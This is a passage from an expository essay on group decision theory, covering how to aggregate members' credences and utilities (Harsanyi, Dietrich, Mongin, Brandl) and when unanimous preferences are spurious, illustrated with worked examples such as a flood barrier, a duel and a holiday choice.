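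A group can give more weight to the credences of a member who knows more about the facts without giving more weight to that member's utilities. Suppose Ben knows more about rivers and the committee gives his credence a weight of 0.6. The probability of a flood rises to 0.40 with the linear pool and 0.35 with the geometric pool, and either is high enough to favour the barrier, which Ben opposes.

Ben may notice this and understate his credence. If he reported 0.5 instead of 0.6, the linear pool would put the probability of a flood at only 0.30, and not building would score higher than building, at 0.70 to 0.68. With a margin this narrow, a better flood survey would probably help more than further argument about the formula.

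### Why add utilities

The main argument for adding utilities comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His theorem concerns lotteries with known odds. Suppose that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the group does so too, and that the group respects the Pareto principle. Then the group's utility for any lottery must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant:

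W(lottery) = a₁U₁(lottery) + a₂U₂(lottery) + … + aₙUₙ(lottery) + b

The weights a₁ to aₙ are positive if the group uses the strong version of the principle.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this using an example of dividing fruit between two people, whom we can call Anna and Ben. Both like bananas best and coconuts least. On the group's scale, giving each of them a banana is worth 1 and giving each a coconut is worth 0. Suppose Anna's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Ben's for a strawberry is 0.8. We want to find the group's utility for giving Anna an apple and Ben a strawberry.

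Consider two ways of using a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Apple for Anna, strawberry for Ben | Coconuts for both |
| In turn | Apple for Anna, coconut for Ben | Coconut for Anna, strawberry for Ben |

Under both arrangements, Anna has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither cares which arrangement the group uses, so by the Pareto principle the group should be indifferent too. Since coconuts for both are worth 0, the value of Anna getting an apple and Ben a strawberry must equal the value of Anna getting an apple and Ben a coconut, plus the value of Anna getting a coconut and Ben a strawberry.

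Anna is also indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of a banana and a 40 percent chance of a coconut. If Ben gets a coconut either way, the Pareto principle implies that her apple is worth 0.6 times as much to the group as a banana for her alone. Ben's strawberry is likewise worth 0.8 times as much as a banana for him alone. The total value of Anna's apple and Ben's strawberry to the group is 0.6a + 0.8b, where a is the group's value for giving only Anna a banana and b is its value for giving only Ben one. These two values are the weights in Harsanyi's formula.

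### Why the theorem needs shared probabilities

The argument relies on Anna and Ben agreeing about the coin. Suppose we replace heads with a flood, to which Ben assigns probability 0.6. His chance of a strawberry is then 0.6 in the first arrangement and 0.4 in the second, so he is no longer indifferent between them, and the proof fails at its first step.

Mongin and Pivato explain the failure algebraically. If the group's score for every act must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each person's utility in a state counts in proportion to that person's credence in the state. With equal weights, Anna's and Ben's utilities would count in the ratio 1 to 6 if there is a flood, and 9 to 4 if there is not. But a group with a single utility function has to use the same ratio in both states. These requirements are compatible only if Anna and Ben have the same credences, so that the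 ratio never changes, if they have the same utilities, so that the ratio makes no difference, or if one of them has a weight of zero, which makes the other a dictator.

Two-stage aggregation avoids the problem by applying Harsanyi's argument only to gambles whose odds everyone accepts, such as coin tosses. This is enough to justify adding people's utilities for outcomes, but it doesn't settle how to pool their credences about the river.

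### What the sum measures

Harsanyi saw his theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare two ways of distributing ten units of well-being between two people. In one outcome each person has five units, and in the other one person has all ten. If utility is the square root of well-being, total utility is 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one, although total well-being is the same.

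The objection also applies to the committee. Ben's figure of 0.38 means he is indifferent between the barrier and a gamble with a 38 percent chance of an open riverfront and a 62 percent chance of a flooded town. Someone just as fond of the riverfront but more cautious would give the barrier a higher utility. So the sum reflects both people's attitudes to risk and their attachment to the river, and a committee that wanted to add up well-being alone would have to separate the two.

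The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the weights must be equal if everyone's well-being is on one scale and it makes no difference who has which level. Without a way to compare different people's well-being, the theorem can rule out almost nothing. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, points out that in a group with at least as many members as there are outcomes, almost any utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, if some weights can be negative.

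### Brandl's rule

Brandl's own rule fixes the scaling, the weights and the pooling method. It excludes anyone who is indifferent between all acts, scales each remaining person's utilities from 0 to 1 and adds them with equal weights, then averages those people's credences with equal weights. For Anna and Ben, this is the procedure above with the linear pool, so they should build the barrier.

Two of Brandl's six conditions are the most important. One applies when a group is indifferent between two acts and one of its members is indifferent between all acts. If that member comes to prefer one of the two acts, the group should prefer it too, provided that the member's new credences agree with the group's about how likely each act is to produce each outcome. This proviso prevents the group from counting a preference that depends on a disagreement about the facts.

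The other condition concerns redundant acts, which every member considers exactly as good as some other act. If people revise only their preferences about redundant acts, the group's ranking of the remaining acts should not change. This condition keeps each person's weight the same from one decision to the next and ensures that the group's probabilities don't depend on anyone's utilities. Brandl therefore derives the separation of beliefs from values instead of assuming it.

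The remaining conditions are milder. One requires the group to treat everyone alike. Without it, each person can have two different fixed weights, one for credences and one for utilities, which would let the committee trust Ben more about rivers. The proof requires at least three people and four outcomes, so Anna and Ben can use the rule, but the theorem doesn't justify it for a group of two.

Scaling from 0 to 1 is the weakest part of the rule. Suppose someone adds a fourth outcome to the list, moving the whole town to higher ground, which nobody intends to do. Ben thinks this would be as bad as a flood. Anna thinks it would be worse than a flood by as much as a flood is worse than an open riverfront. Her utility for a flooded town rises from 0 to 0.5, and her utility for a protected town rises from 0.98 to 0.99. With the linear pool, not building now scores 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.74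 and building scores 0.685, so the committee leaves the riverfront open, and Anna loses the argument because of her strong opinion about an irrelevant outcome.

Brandl accepts that the scaling makes sense only if the list includes each person's best and worst feasible outcomes, and that fixed weights are less appealing when a group faces different lists at different times. A committee can protect itself by settling the list before anyone states a utility, but someone still has to decide what to include.

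### Dietrich's theorem

Brandl's conditions do not require the group to update consistently when news arrives. Dietrich adds this requirement and reaches a different rule. He allows any number of states except two, and assumes that there is at least one state that everyone considers possible. The group always ranks acts by expected utility, using probabilities and utilities that it derives from its members' current preferences. He then imposes three conditions:

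- When everyone learns that some states are impossible, the group's new preferences must be its old ones conditional on that news.
- When all members have the same credences about everything and are all indifferent between two acts, the group must be indifferent too.
- Small changes in members' preferences must not make the group's preferences jump.

Dietrich proves that, if members' utilities stay fixed, the only rules that meet these conditions take a weighted sum of utilities and a geometric pool of credences. He calls these rules linear-geometric, and rules that average both utilities and credences linear-linear. If utilities can change, the weights may depend on them but still not on anyone's credences. When there is only one state, the theorem reduces to Harsanyi's.

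The proof for credences starts with the case where everyone learns that only two states are possible. Each member's new credences then depend only on the ratio between that member's earlier credences in the two states, so the group's ratio must depend only on the members' ratios. With three states, the ratio of state 1 to state 3 is the ratio of state 1 to state 2 multiplied by the ratio of state 2 to state 3. This holds for the group as well as for each member, so applying the group's formula to the product of two sets of ratios must give the product of the two results. The only continuous formulas that do this raise each member's ratio to a fixed power and multiply the results together. If the group must adopt any credences that all its members share, the powers must add up to one, which gives the geometric pool.

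The theorem needs at least three states. With only two, news that rules out one leaves everyone certain of the other, so any sensible pool passes the test. The theorem therefore can't settle the argument between Anna and Ben, whose only states are flood and no flood.

### The duel with three states

Dietrich illustrates the theorem with his version of the duel, in which the first man values losing at −5 and the reckless second man values it at 0. The group's utility is therefore 0.5 if the first man wins, −2 if the second does and 0 if they don't fight.

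In state 1 the first man is stronger and would win. In state 2 the second man is stronger and would win. In state 3 they are equally strong, but the second man would win because he has a better weapon. The men then learn that the second man does not have a better weapon, which rules out state 3.

| | Probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 | Value of the duel | Probabilities of states 1 and 2 after the news | Value of the duel after the news |
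|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Second man | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear-linear group | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.72, 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Linear-geometric group | 0.50, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.01 |

Both groups reject the duel at first. The linear-linear group's probabilities imply that, if state 3 is ruled out, the first man would win with probability 0.50/0.60 = 0.83. The duel would then be worth 0.83 × 0.5 − 0.17 × 2 = 0.08, so the group should plan to fight if it learns that there is no better weapon. But when it learns this, it averages the men's new credences, values the duel at −0.19 and refuses to fight. Dietrich warns that other people can exploit a group that can't carry out its plans. For example, it might pay to reserve a field for the duel and then pay again to cancel. The linear-geometric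 group values the duel at 0.01 after the news, exactly as its earlier probabilities imply.

The linear-geometric group also gets 0.01 if only the second man learns that he has no better weapon. His credence in state 3 falls to zero, and geometric pooling gives zero probability to any state that even one member gives zero.

Dietrich notes that weights based on the men's current preferences can't repair the linear-linear rule unless one man has all the weight on beliefs. But a group that remembers earlier forecasts can adjust the weights by the credence each man gave to the news. The first man gave it 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3, so their weights become 3/4 and 1/4. The probability that the first man wins is then 0.75 × 0.944 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.83, and the duel is worth 0.08 as planned. The theorem excludes this solution because it assumes that the group's preferences depend only on what its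 members think now.

### How finely to describe the states

The best argument for averaging credences comes from cases like Rodrigo and Stefan's rain forecasts, where splitting a state changes the geometric pool but not the linear one. If Anna and Ben pool geometrically, splitting "no flood" into a dry period and a wet period in which the banks hold can reverse their decision.

| | Dry | Wet, but no flood | Flood |
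|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Linear pool | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Geometric pool | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Neither Anna nor Ben has changed their mind about a flood, and the linear pool still gives it 0.35. The geometric pool has risen from 0.29 to 0.35 because they disagree so much about dry weather that it gives "no flood" less probability. Not building scores 0.65 now and building still scores 0.68, so the committee should build after all. With three states, Dietrich's theorem applies and supports the geometric pool, but it does not determine whether the committee should use three states or two.

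Dietrich has two replies. In the first, he distinguishes whether a group can be a perfectly rational agent from how to run a real group. A perfectly rational agent has credences about a fixed set of states, which describe everything in such detail that they can't be divided further. He concedes that no actual group can work with such a set.

His other reply is that averaging doesn't protect real groups either. The states in a model usually reflect the possibilities people have in mind, so a finer list often means they have thought of something new. They may then revise their credences in the old events too. If Ben had never considered a long dry period, seeing it on the list might lower his credence in a flood from 0.6 to 0.5, and the linear pool would fall to 0.30.

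Changing the list of states can change the probability a linear pool gives to a flood, but only if some member's own probability for the flood has changed. A geometric pool can give a different probability even if every member's stays the same. A group that uses geometric pooling should therefore agree on the list of states before anyone knows which list favours which act, just as a group that averages without keeping records should agree on when to pool.

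Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object to using a single theorem, as Dietrich does, to settle both halves of the procedure, because how to combine beliefs is a question about knowledge and how to combine utilities is a question of ethics. Different pools suit different kinds of evidence, but the case for adding utilities doesn't depend on where anyone's evidence came from. On this view, Anna and Ben can accept Harsanyi's sum and still choose a pool based on what each has read about the river.

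## Why separate pooling can overrule a preference everyone shares

Anna and Ben disagreed about the barrier, so any decision would disappoint one of them. In the duel, however, the two-stage method overrules a preference both men share. Readers may suspect that the averaging causes this, and hope that a different pooling rule or different weights would respect that preference.

Mongin shows how to construct such cases with only two outcomes and one uncertain event. Suppose Mara and Jon are planning a holiday. Mara values the mountains at 1 and the seaside at 0, and Jon values them the other way round. The local team plays a cup final on Saturday, and Mara and Jon could let the result decide where they go. Mara's credence that the team will win is 0.7 and Jon's is 0.3.

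| | If the team wins | If it does not | Mara's score | Jon's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act a | Mountains | Seaside | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Act b | Seaside | Mountains | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both prefer act a, because each expects it to lead to their own favourite. But with equal weights, the mountains and the seaside are each worth 0.5 to the group. Both acts then score 0.5 whatever the pooled credence is, so the group is indifferent between them even though both members prefer a.

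The disagreement about the match need not be large. If Jon's credence were 0.6, both would think the team likely to win and the recipe would fail for that event. But they could add a spinner that both agree has an 80 percent chance of landing on green. The event "the team wins and the spinner lands on green" has a probability of 0.56 for Mara and 0.48 for Jon, so the recipe works again. Mongin points out that Savage's theory always allows this, because its states can be divided as finely as anyone likes. So any difference in credences produces infinitely many such cases, provided the two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

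### Changing the weights

Let P be the group's probability that the team wins, and let w be Mara's weight on values. The group's score for act a minus its score for act b is

(2P − 1)(2w − 1)

This is positive only if P and w are both above one half or both below it, so the person whose forecast prevails must also prevail on values. Suppose the group gives Mara's credence a weight of 0.6, because it trusts her more about football, and gives Jon's values a weight of 0.6. Then P is 0.54 and w is 0.4, so the group strictly prefers act b, by 0.508 to 0.492.

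Giving Mara a weight of 0.6 on both beliefs and values makes the group prefer act a to act b, as she and Jon do, but the group still overrules them on another pair. Let act d be the same as act a, except that if the team wins they toss a coin between the mountains and the seaside. Mara scores act d at 0.35 and Jon scores it at 0.85, so both prefer it to act b, which each scores at 0.30. The group scores act d at 0.454 and act b at 0.492. If Mara's weight on beliefs rises to 0.9, the group still ranks act b above act d when the coin is replaced with a 45 percent chance of the mountains. Some lottery of this kind exists whenever her weight on beliefs is below 1.

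The conflict can arise even when people don't agree for opposite reasons. Suppose Mara would like a bicycle for the week and Jon doesn't care whether she has one. She prefers a bet that gives her a bicycle if the team wins to a known 60 percent chance of one. Since Jon is indifferent, under the strong Pareto principle the group should prefer the bet too, so the group's probability of a win must be above 0.6. Jon would like a boat trip, and Mara doesn't care whether he has one. He prefers a known 40 percent chance of the trip to a bet that gives it to him if the team wins. The group's probability must therefore also be below 0.4, so no pooling rule can satisfy both requirements.

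### The theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved the general result for groups that maximise expected utility. They made four assumptions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on its members' credences.
- The group's utilities depend only on its members' utilities.
- If all members have the same credences, the group adopts them.
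- The group never chooses an act when everyone prefers another one that is available.

The only rules for beliefs that meet all four are dictatorial. The group has to copy one member's credences, whatever the others think.

The problem does not depend on the third assumption, which someone who favours multiplicative pooling might reject because independent evidence can justify a group in being more confident than any of its members. Nor does it depend on separating beliefs from values, which someone else might blame. In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish asked which expected-utility rankings would respect the preferences shared by two people with given credences and utilities. They did not require a pooling rule that works for every possible group.

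In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin derives a closely related result for two people. Suppose they have different credences, and their utilities are neither the same nor exactly opposite when put on a common scale. Then any group ranking that satisfies the weak Pareto principle must copy one person's ranking, including the beliefs and values behind it. No ranking satisfies the strong principle, which requires the group to prefer one act to another when one person prefers it and the other is indifferent. If the group copies the indifferent person, it will be indifferent too.

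Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, extended the analysis to Savage's framework and to groups of any size. The result for larger groups requires a stronger assumption about how much their members differ. Utilities are independent if, for each person, there is some pair of prospects between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent, as with Mara's bicycle and Jon's boat trip. Credences are independent if nobody's can be written as a weighted sum of the others'. Under the weak Pareto principle, the group must copy someone's credences if utilities are independent, and someone's utilities if credences are independent. If both are independent, it must copy both from the same person. The strong principle again rules out even these dictatorships, unless everyone agrees about the facts or has essentially the same scale of values.

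Without independence there can be exceptions. Suppose Lena joins the holiday with a credence of 0.1 in a win, and her utility for any outcome is half of Mara's minus half of Jon's. The sum of the three people's expected utilities then gives every act the same score as it would get from a group with a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 1.5 times Mara's plus 0.5 times Jon's. That group respects every shared preference and doesn't copy any one person. But this works only if Lena wants Mara to have her bicycle and begrudges Jon his boat trip in exactly the right proportions. The exception disappears once she has a wish that the other two don't share.

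### Dropping the Pareto principle for acts

According to Mongin, most writers respond by keeping expected utility for the group and giving up the Pareto principle for acts. They can still apply the principle to outcomes, as two-stage aggregation does. Mongin also prefers this response, though he calls his preference highly qualified. He imagines an insurer who consults a panel of experts about a new policy. The insurer is a person making a decision, so it would be odd to require less coherence of the insurer than of the experts. But this approach requires the insurer to know each expert's credences and utilities separately, whereas a method that respects overall preferences requires much less information.

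The drawback is that the group may make a decision that none of its members would defend. If it picks act b, Mara and Jon could both object. The argument that their agreement should carry no weight, because their reasons conflict, has to be strong enough to justify overruling them both.

Limiting the Pareto principle to cases where the agreement is public does not solve the problem. Chambers and Hayashi (2014), in *Preference Aggregation With Incomplete Information*, studied people with private information and applied the principle only when it is common knowledge that everyone prefers an option, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Together with a dominance condition, even this limited principle requires the members to have a common prior. Gilboa and colleagues showed that narrower principles that also depend on people's beliefs can restore consistency.

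### Dropping expected utility for the group

Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, argue that two of Savage's postulates each conflict with the strong Pareto principle, so a group that abandons only one of them still faces a conflict. These two postulates are the basis for inferring beliefs from bets. One requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state, and the other requires that the choice of bet not depend on the prize.

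We can see both conflicts by adding up Mara's and Jon's expected utilities. Mara's values count more if the team wins, because she thinks a win is more likely than Jon does, so the total favours the mountains after a win and the seaside otherwise. The total also favours betting on a win when the prize is a bicycle for Mara, and against a win when the prize is a boat trip for Jon.

Even a weaker version of the postulate about outcomes causes trouble. This version, statewise dominance, says that an act should be at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. When Mara and Jon have equal weights, the group considers the mountains and the seaside equally good, so acts a and b give it equally good outcomes whoever wins the match. Any group that respects statewise dominance must therefore be indifferent between a and b, however it thinks about uncertainty.

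Zuber (2015) proves a general version in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*. It covers a wide class of preferences that satisfy statewise dominance, including those of people who judge each act by its lowest expected utility across a range of probabilities. Preferences in this class have to follow expected utility only for lotteries with stated odds. If each person has a preference between two outcomes that everyone else is indifferent between, a group with preferences in this class can satisfy the strong Pareto principle only if all its members maximise expected utility with the same credences.

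Relaxing expected utility for the members therefore creates new conflicts, even among people with identical beliefs. Suppose Mara and Jon both think a team's probability of winning could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and both judge a plan by its worst case in that range. The first plan gives Mara a prize worth 1 if the team wins and Jon a prize worth 1 if it doesn't, so each values the plan at 0.3. The second gives each of them a known 40 percent chance of their prize, so each values it at 0.4. Both prefer the second plan, but its expected total utility is only 0.8, while the first plan's total is 1 whether or not the team wins.

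*Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, by Alon and Gayer (2016), applies worst-case reasoning only to the group. Its members maximise expected utility, but their disagreement gives the group a set of probabilities. The method replaces the full Pareto principle with two other Pareto-type conditions, so the group need not adopt the preference Mara and Jon share. If the group's probabilities run from 0.3 to 0.7 and Mara's values have a weight of 0.6, both acts have a worst-case value of 0.46, and the group is again indifferent.

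### Letting the group leave some options unranked

A group could also decline to rank some pairs of acts. In 2016 Eric Danan and colleagues studied people who each have a set of probabilities and prefer one act to another only if it does at least as well under all of them. If the group does the same and satisfies the Pareto principle, its set must lie inside the overlap of the sets of everyone it gives positive weight. If Mara's set is 0.6 to 0.8 and Jon's is 0.5 to 0.7, the group can use 0.6 to 0.7. It will then rank more pairs than either of them does, which is strange for a group that was supposed to be more hesitant. If Jon's set is 0.2 to 0.4, there is no overlap, and the group has to give one of them no weight.

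Sets with sharp edges may seem to be the problem, since people usually find some probabilities more plausible than others without ruling any out. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, which first appeared in August 2025, allows for this. Each person attaches an allowance c(p) to each probability p. The allowance is zero for the probabilities they find most plausible and larger for those they find less plausible. They prefer act f to act g if, for every p,

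expected utility of f + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g

So f may do worse than g under an implausible probability, but only by a limited amount. The theorem shows that the group's allowance for each p must be at least as large as each member's allowance multiplied by that member's weight. But the group's allowance must be zero for some p, so every member with positive weight must also have an allowance of zero at that p. If Mara finds 0.65 most plausible and Jon finds 0.64 most plausible, the group must give one of them zero weight, even if their views are otherwise almost identical.

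This already assumes very little about these preferences, which can be incomplete and even intransitive. The same bound on the group's allowances also follows from a weaker condition than the Pareto principle. The group only has to respect agreement about certain outcomes and, when an act such as the bicycle or the boat trip matters to only one person, follow that person's ranking.

### Letting the group's utility depend on the state

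A weighted sum of everyone's expected utilities satisfies every version of the Pareto principle if all the weights are positive. The sum also has the form of an expected utility, provided the value of an outcome to the group can vary with the state. Mongin calls this resolution mathematically trivial and notes that it leaves the group's probabilities undetermined, which is the identification problem again. Mara and Jon can choose a holiday this way, but they still have no group probability that the team will win.

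Mongin then tried to determine the group's probabilities by also asking what people would prefer if the odds were stipulated, a method that Karni, Schmeidler and Vind published in 1983. If the group must respect agreement on these questions as well, part of the impossibility returns. For any set of states in which people's tastes are independent, the group must copy one member's relative credences. States in which people have similar tastes are exempt. If Mara and Jon would both rather stay indoors when it rains, wherever they are, the rainy states may be exempt. Mongin concludes that state-dependent utility weakens the original paradox but does not remove it.

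### Accepting a dictator for beliefs

A group that adopts an expert's credences can satisfy the Pareto principle only if it also adopts the expert's values, and few people who want experts to settle the facts want that. Suppose Mara is an expert on football and the group adopts her credence of 0.7, but gives Jon's values a weight of 0.6. The group then scores act a at 0.46 and act b at 0.54, although Mara and Jon both prefer act a. Giving Mara's values more weight than Jon's would prevent this mistake. But as long as Jon's values have any weight, the group will disagree with him about bets on his own boat trip, even though those bets don't matter to Mara.

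### Giving up a little of both

Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, weaken the Pareto principle and statewise dominance together. They require the group to prefer an act only when both principles favour it. With their other conditions, this leads to a mixture of the two methods of aggregation:

score = γ · W(a) + (1 − γ) · V(a)

Here W is the ex ante score, V is the two-stage score and γ is a number from 0 to 1. In the holiday example with equal weights, act a ranks higher for any γ above zero, because the acts have equal two-stage scores.

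They contrast the duel with a case where the two-stage method looks worse. A father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study for whichever child does better in the next school test. Each child cares only about their own years at university and thinks they have a one in three chance of winning. Each therefore expects about 2.7 years (8/3) from the contest and prefers the three-year degree. The two-stage method chooses the contest because it produces eight years of study in total, whoever wins, instead of six.

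Under the mixture, the group rejects the duel if γ is below about 0.95 and pays for both degrees if γ is above 0.75. A group with a γ of 0.8 would therefore overrule the duellists but not the children. Ceron and Vergopoulos suggest reading γ as a measure of paternalism, with lower values more paternalistic, but their conditions don't determine what it should be.

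## Telling genuine agreement from spurious agreement

A group that overrules a preference all its members share needs a reason to disregard their agreement. Mongin offered one in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997, nearly two decades before a journal published it. He imagines an observer who ranks options on behalf of a group, and he starts from three premises:

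- The observer must have reasons for ranking one option above another.
- The bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason.
- The observer can draw reasons only from the members' preferences and from the members' own reasons for them.

The second premise is the most controversial. Mongin points out that preferring reading to gymnastics does not by itself give someone a claim to more public money for libraries. He sees no reason why the claim should become stronger when everyone has the same taste. Under the third premise, the observer cannot add values of their own, which is in keeping with the individualism behind the Pareto principle.

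Given these premises, only the members' reasons can justify the observer's ranking. If everyone prefers an option for the same reasons, the observer can adopt those reasons. If they prefer it for contradictory reasons, the observer would need a rule for deciding between those reasons, and the third premise excludes such a rule. Their agreement therefore gives the observer no reason to favour the option.

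Mongin gives the example of a proposed bridge between two countries, L and T. L is poor but has old crafts, peaceful communities and farming that does little harm to the environment. T has modernised fast, damaging its traditions and environment. An international organisation will build the bridge if the people of L agree. One group in L expects a large influx of goods, people and techniques from T, and hopes this will end a way of life they consider backward. The other group wants the old way of life to survive, and thinks L is too small to interest T's businesses. They expect the bridge only to make life a little easier for the poor. Both groups want the bridge, but they disagree about what it will do and about whether the old way of life should survive. Mongin concludes that the organisation should not use their unanimity as an argument for paying for the bridge.

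He does not conclude that the bridge would be a mistake. An observer convinced by one group's reasons could support the bridge for those reasons. Mongin and Pivato's survey gives a numerical example in which people with conflicting reasons still favour a good option. With a certain project, one person would gain 20 and another would lose 10 in the first state, and the reverse would happen in the second. Each person gives a probability of 0.6 to the state in which they gain, so each values the project at 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Their reasons conflict as sharply as the duellists' do. But the project produces a total gain of 10 in either state, so the two-stage method approves it too, whereas the duel produces a total loss of 4 whoever wins.

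### When people agree on the probabilities

Mongin uses an urn example to show that agreement can be spurious even when people share both their values and their credences. Suppose one in ten balls in the urn is white. Two people each draw a ball in private, look at it and put it back. An observer who has seen neither ball asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (zero or two).

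Someone who drew a white ball will answer 0.1, because the total is even only if the other person also drew a white one. Someone who drew a black ball will answer 0.9. If both people answer 0.1, the observer can infer that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even. The same problem affects their preferences. With the same values and the same credence, both would rather bet on an odd total, but the observer should bet on an even one.

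Pooling the two answers doesn't help. The linear and geometric pools both give 0.1. The multiplicative pool, starting from the prior probability of 0.82 for an even total, gives about 0.003, because it treats the answers as two independent pieces of evidence against an even total. The multiplicative pool gives the right result only if the group applies it to the four possible pairs of colours. Each person has ruled out two of the pairs, and together they have ruled out all but two white balls.

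Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, call this kind of situation complementary ignorance. In their example, Alice and Bob will share the winnings from a bet on whether a card drawn from a pack with one joker is the joker or an ordinary card. Alice privately learns that the card is not from a black suit, and Bob learns that it is not from a red one. Each then has a credence of 0.96 that it is an ordinary card and wants to bet on that. But a card from neither a black suit nor a red one must be the joker. A group that averaged their credences would give the joker a probability of 0.04 and make the wrong bet.

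A defender of averaging could reply that it is meant for people's initial beliefs, before they receive any private information. Mongin and Pivato answer that the beliefs that matter in practice nearly always rest on some information, and that the line between initial and later beliefs is partly conventional. They suggest that a group's beliefs should depend on both its members' beliefs and where those beliefs came from.

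Beliefs can also match when the reasoning behind them conflicts. Dietrich calls a shared preference indirectly spurious if the beliefs behind it are themselves based on conflicting beliefs. He imagines people who all want the United Kingdom to stay in the European Union because they think leaving would harm the economy. Some think the government's advisers predicted harm and were right, while others think the advisers said there would be none and were wrong.

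Suppose one person has a credence of 0.9 that the advisers predicted harm and 0.9 that they were right, while another has a credence of 0.1 in each. If both treat the two questions as independent, both have a credence of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 that leaving would do harm. They will stop agreeing once they read the advisers' report, whatever is in it. If the advisers predicted harm, the first person's credence becomes 0.9 and the second's 0.1. If the advisers denied harm, these are reversed.

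The problem can arise even among people who consider exactly the same probabilities plausible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows this with two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both think the probability of the first of two states could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A reform would give Ann 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, and Bob the reverse. The status quo gives each of them 0. Neither is willing to say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform has an expected value of 10 for Ann if the probability is 0.8, and for Bob if it is 0.2. A group that respected their shared refusal could not endorse the status quo either, even though the reform would cause a total loss of 40 in both states.

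### Testing an agreement

These examples suggest that a real group can test whether its agreement is genuine by asking members for their reasons, having them share their evidence, and then checking whether they still agree.

Asking for credences and utilities separately exposes the conflict between the duellists or between the two groups in L. In the example of the advisers, everyone gives the same figure, so the group also has to ask what each person bases it on. Dietrich notes that you can't tell the order of someone's reasoning from the logical links between their beliefs. A person might infer that leaving is harmful from what they think the advisers said, or might already be sure that it is harmful and guess from that what the advisers said.

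Sharing evidence resolves the two cases of private information. Alice and Bob need only tell each other what they have learned. In the urn example, just exchanging answers is enough. When each person hears the other say 0.1, they realise that the other also drew a white ball, and both become certain that the total is even. But Mongin conjectures that in more complicated cases people could exchange and revise their answers any given number of times and still agree on something misleading. Exchanging the evidence itself is therefore safer.

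If people's credences converge, their shared preference may survive, break down or reverse. The table shows what happens when both people's credences in the first state converge to 0.6 (the first state is the team winning in the holiday example and the first man winning in the duel).

| | With their original credences | With a shared credence of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Project with a total gain of 10 | Both want it and value it at 8 | Both still want it and value it at 8 and 2 |
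| Mara and Jon's holiday | Both prefer act a, by 0.7 to 0.3 | Mara prefers act a and Jon prefers act b, each by 0.6 to 0.4 |
| Duel | Both want to fight and value it at 0.10 | Both want to go home, because they value fighting at −1.4 and −2.6 |

Both people would still support the project at any shared credence between 1/3 and 2/3, so the group can approve it without settling exactly who is right. Mara and Jon turn out to have an ordinary conflict of interest, which the group must resolve by weighing their values. The duellists agree again, but on the opposite choice.

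Sometimes the evidence is easy to get. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes two camps choosing a voting rule for a proposed amendment. Supporters and opponents each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side, so both back a rule that requires a two-thirds majority. An accurate poll would show one camp that it was going to lose.

If the members can't resolve their differences, those differences may be a reason for caution even when the members agree on what to do. Yang considers a decision maker whose experts all value an act at 100 but have very different beliefs about what will happen. Their disagreement may make the decision maker doubt their expertise and choose a safe option, even though every expert would choose the act.

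### Agreement without shared reasons

The test does not settle what to do when people have shared all their evidence and still agree for conflicting reasons. In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) describes two people considering an investment that will return ten times their money if two independent conditions are met, and nothing otherwise. The first person gives the conditions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second 0.1 and 0.9. Each therefore gives the investment a 9 percent chance of success, less than the 10 percent needed to break even, so neither wants to invest. But if they pooled their views on each condition separately and arrived at 0.5 for both, the chance of success would be 25 percent, and they should invest.

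Nehring thinks the right decision depends on whose money it is. If it belongs to the two investors, he thinks there is a strong case for respecting their shared preference. They already know each other's opinions and have not changed their minds, so both reject the figure of 25 percent. Acting on that figure would mean telling them what they ought to believe. He defends leaving them alone in two ways. The pluralist defence is that rational people can start from different priors, so disagreement does not show that anyone has reasoned badly. The liberal defence is that one of them may well have made a mistake, but people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs.

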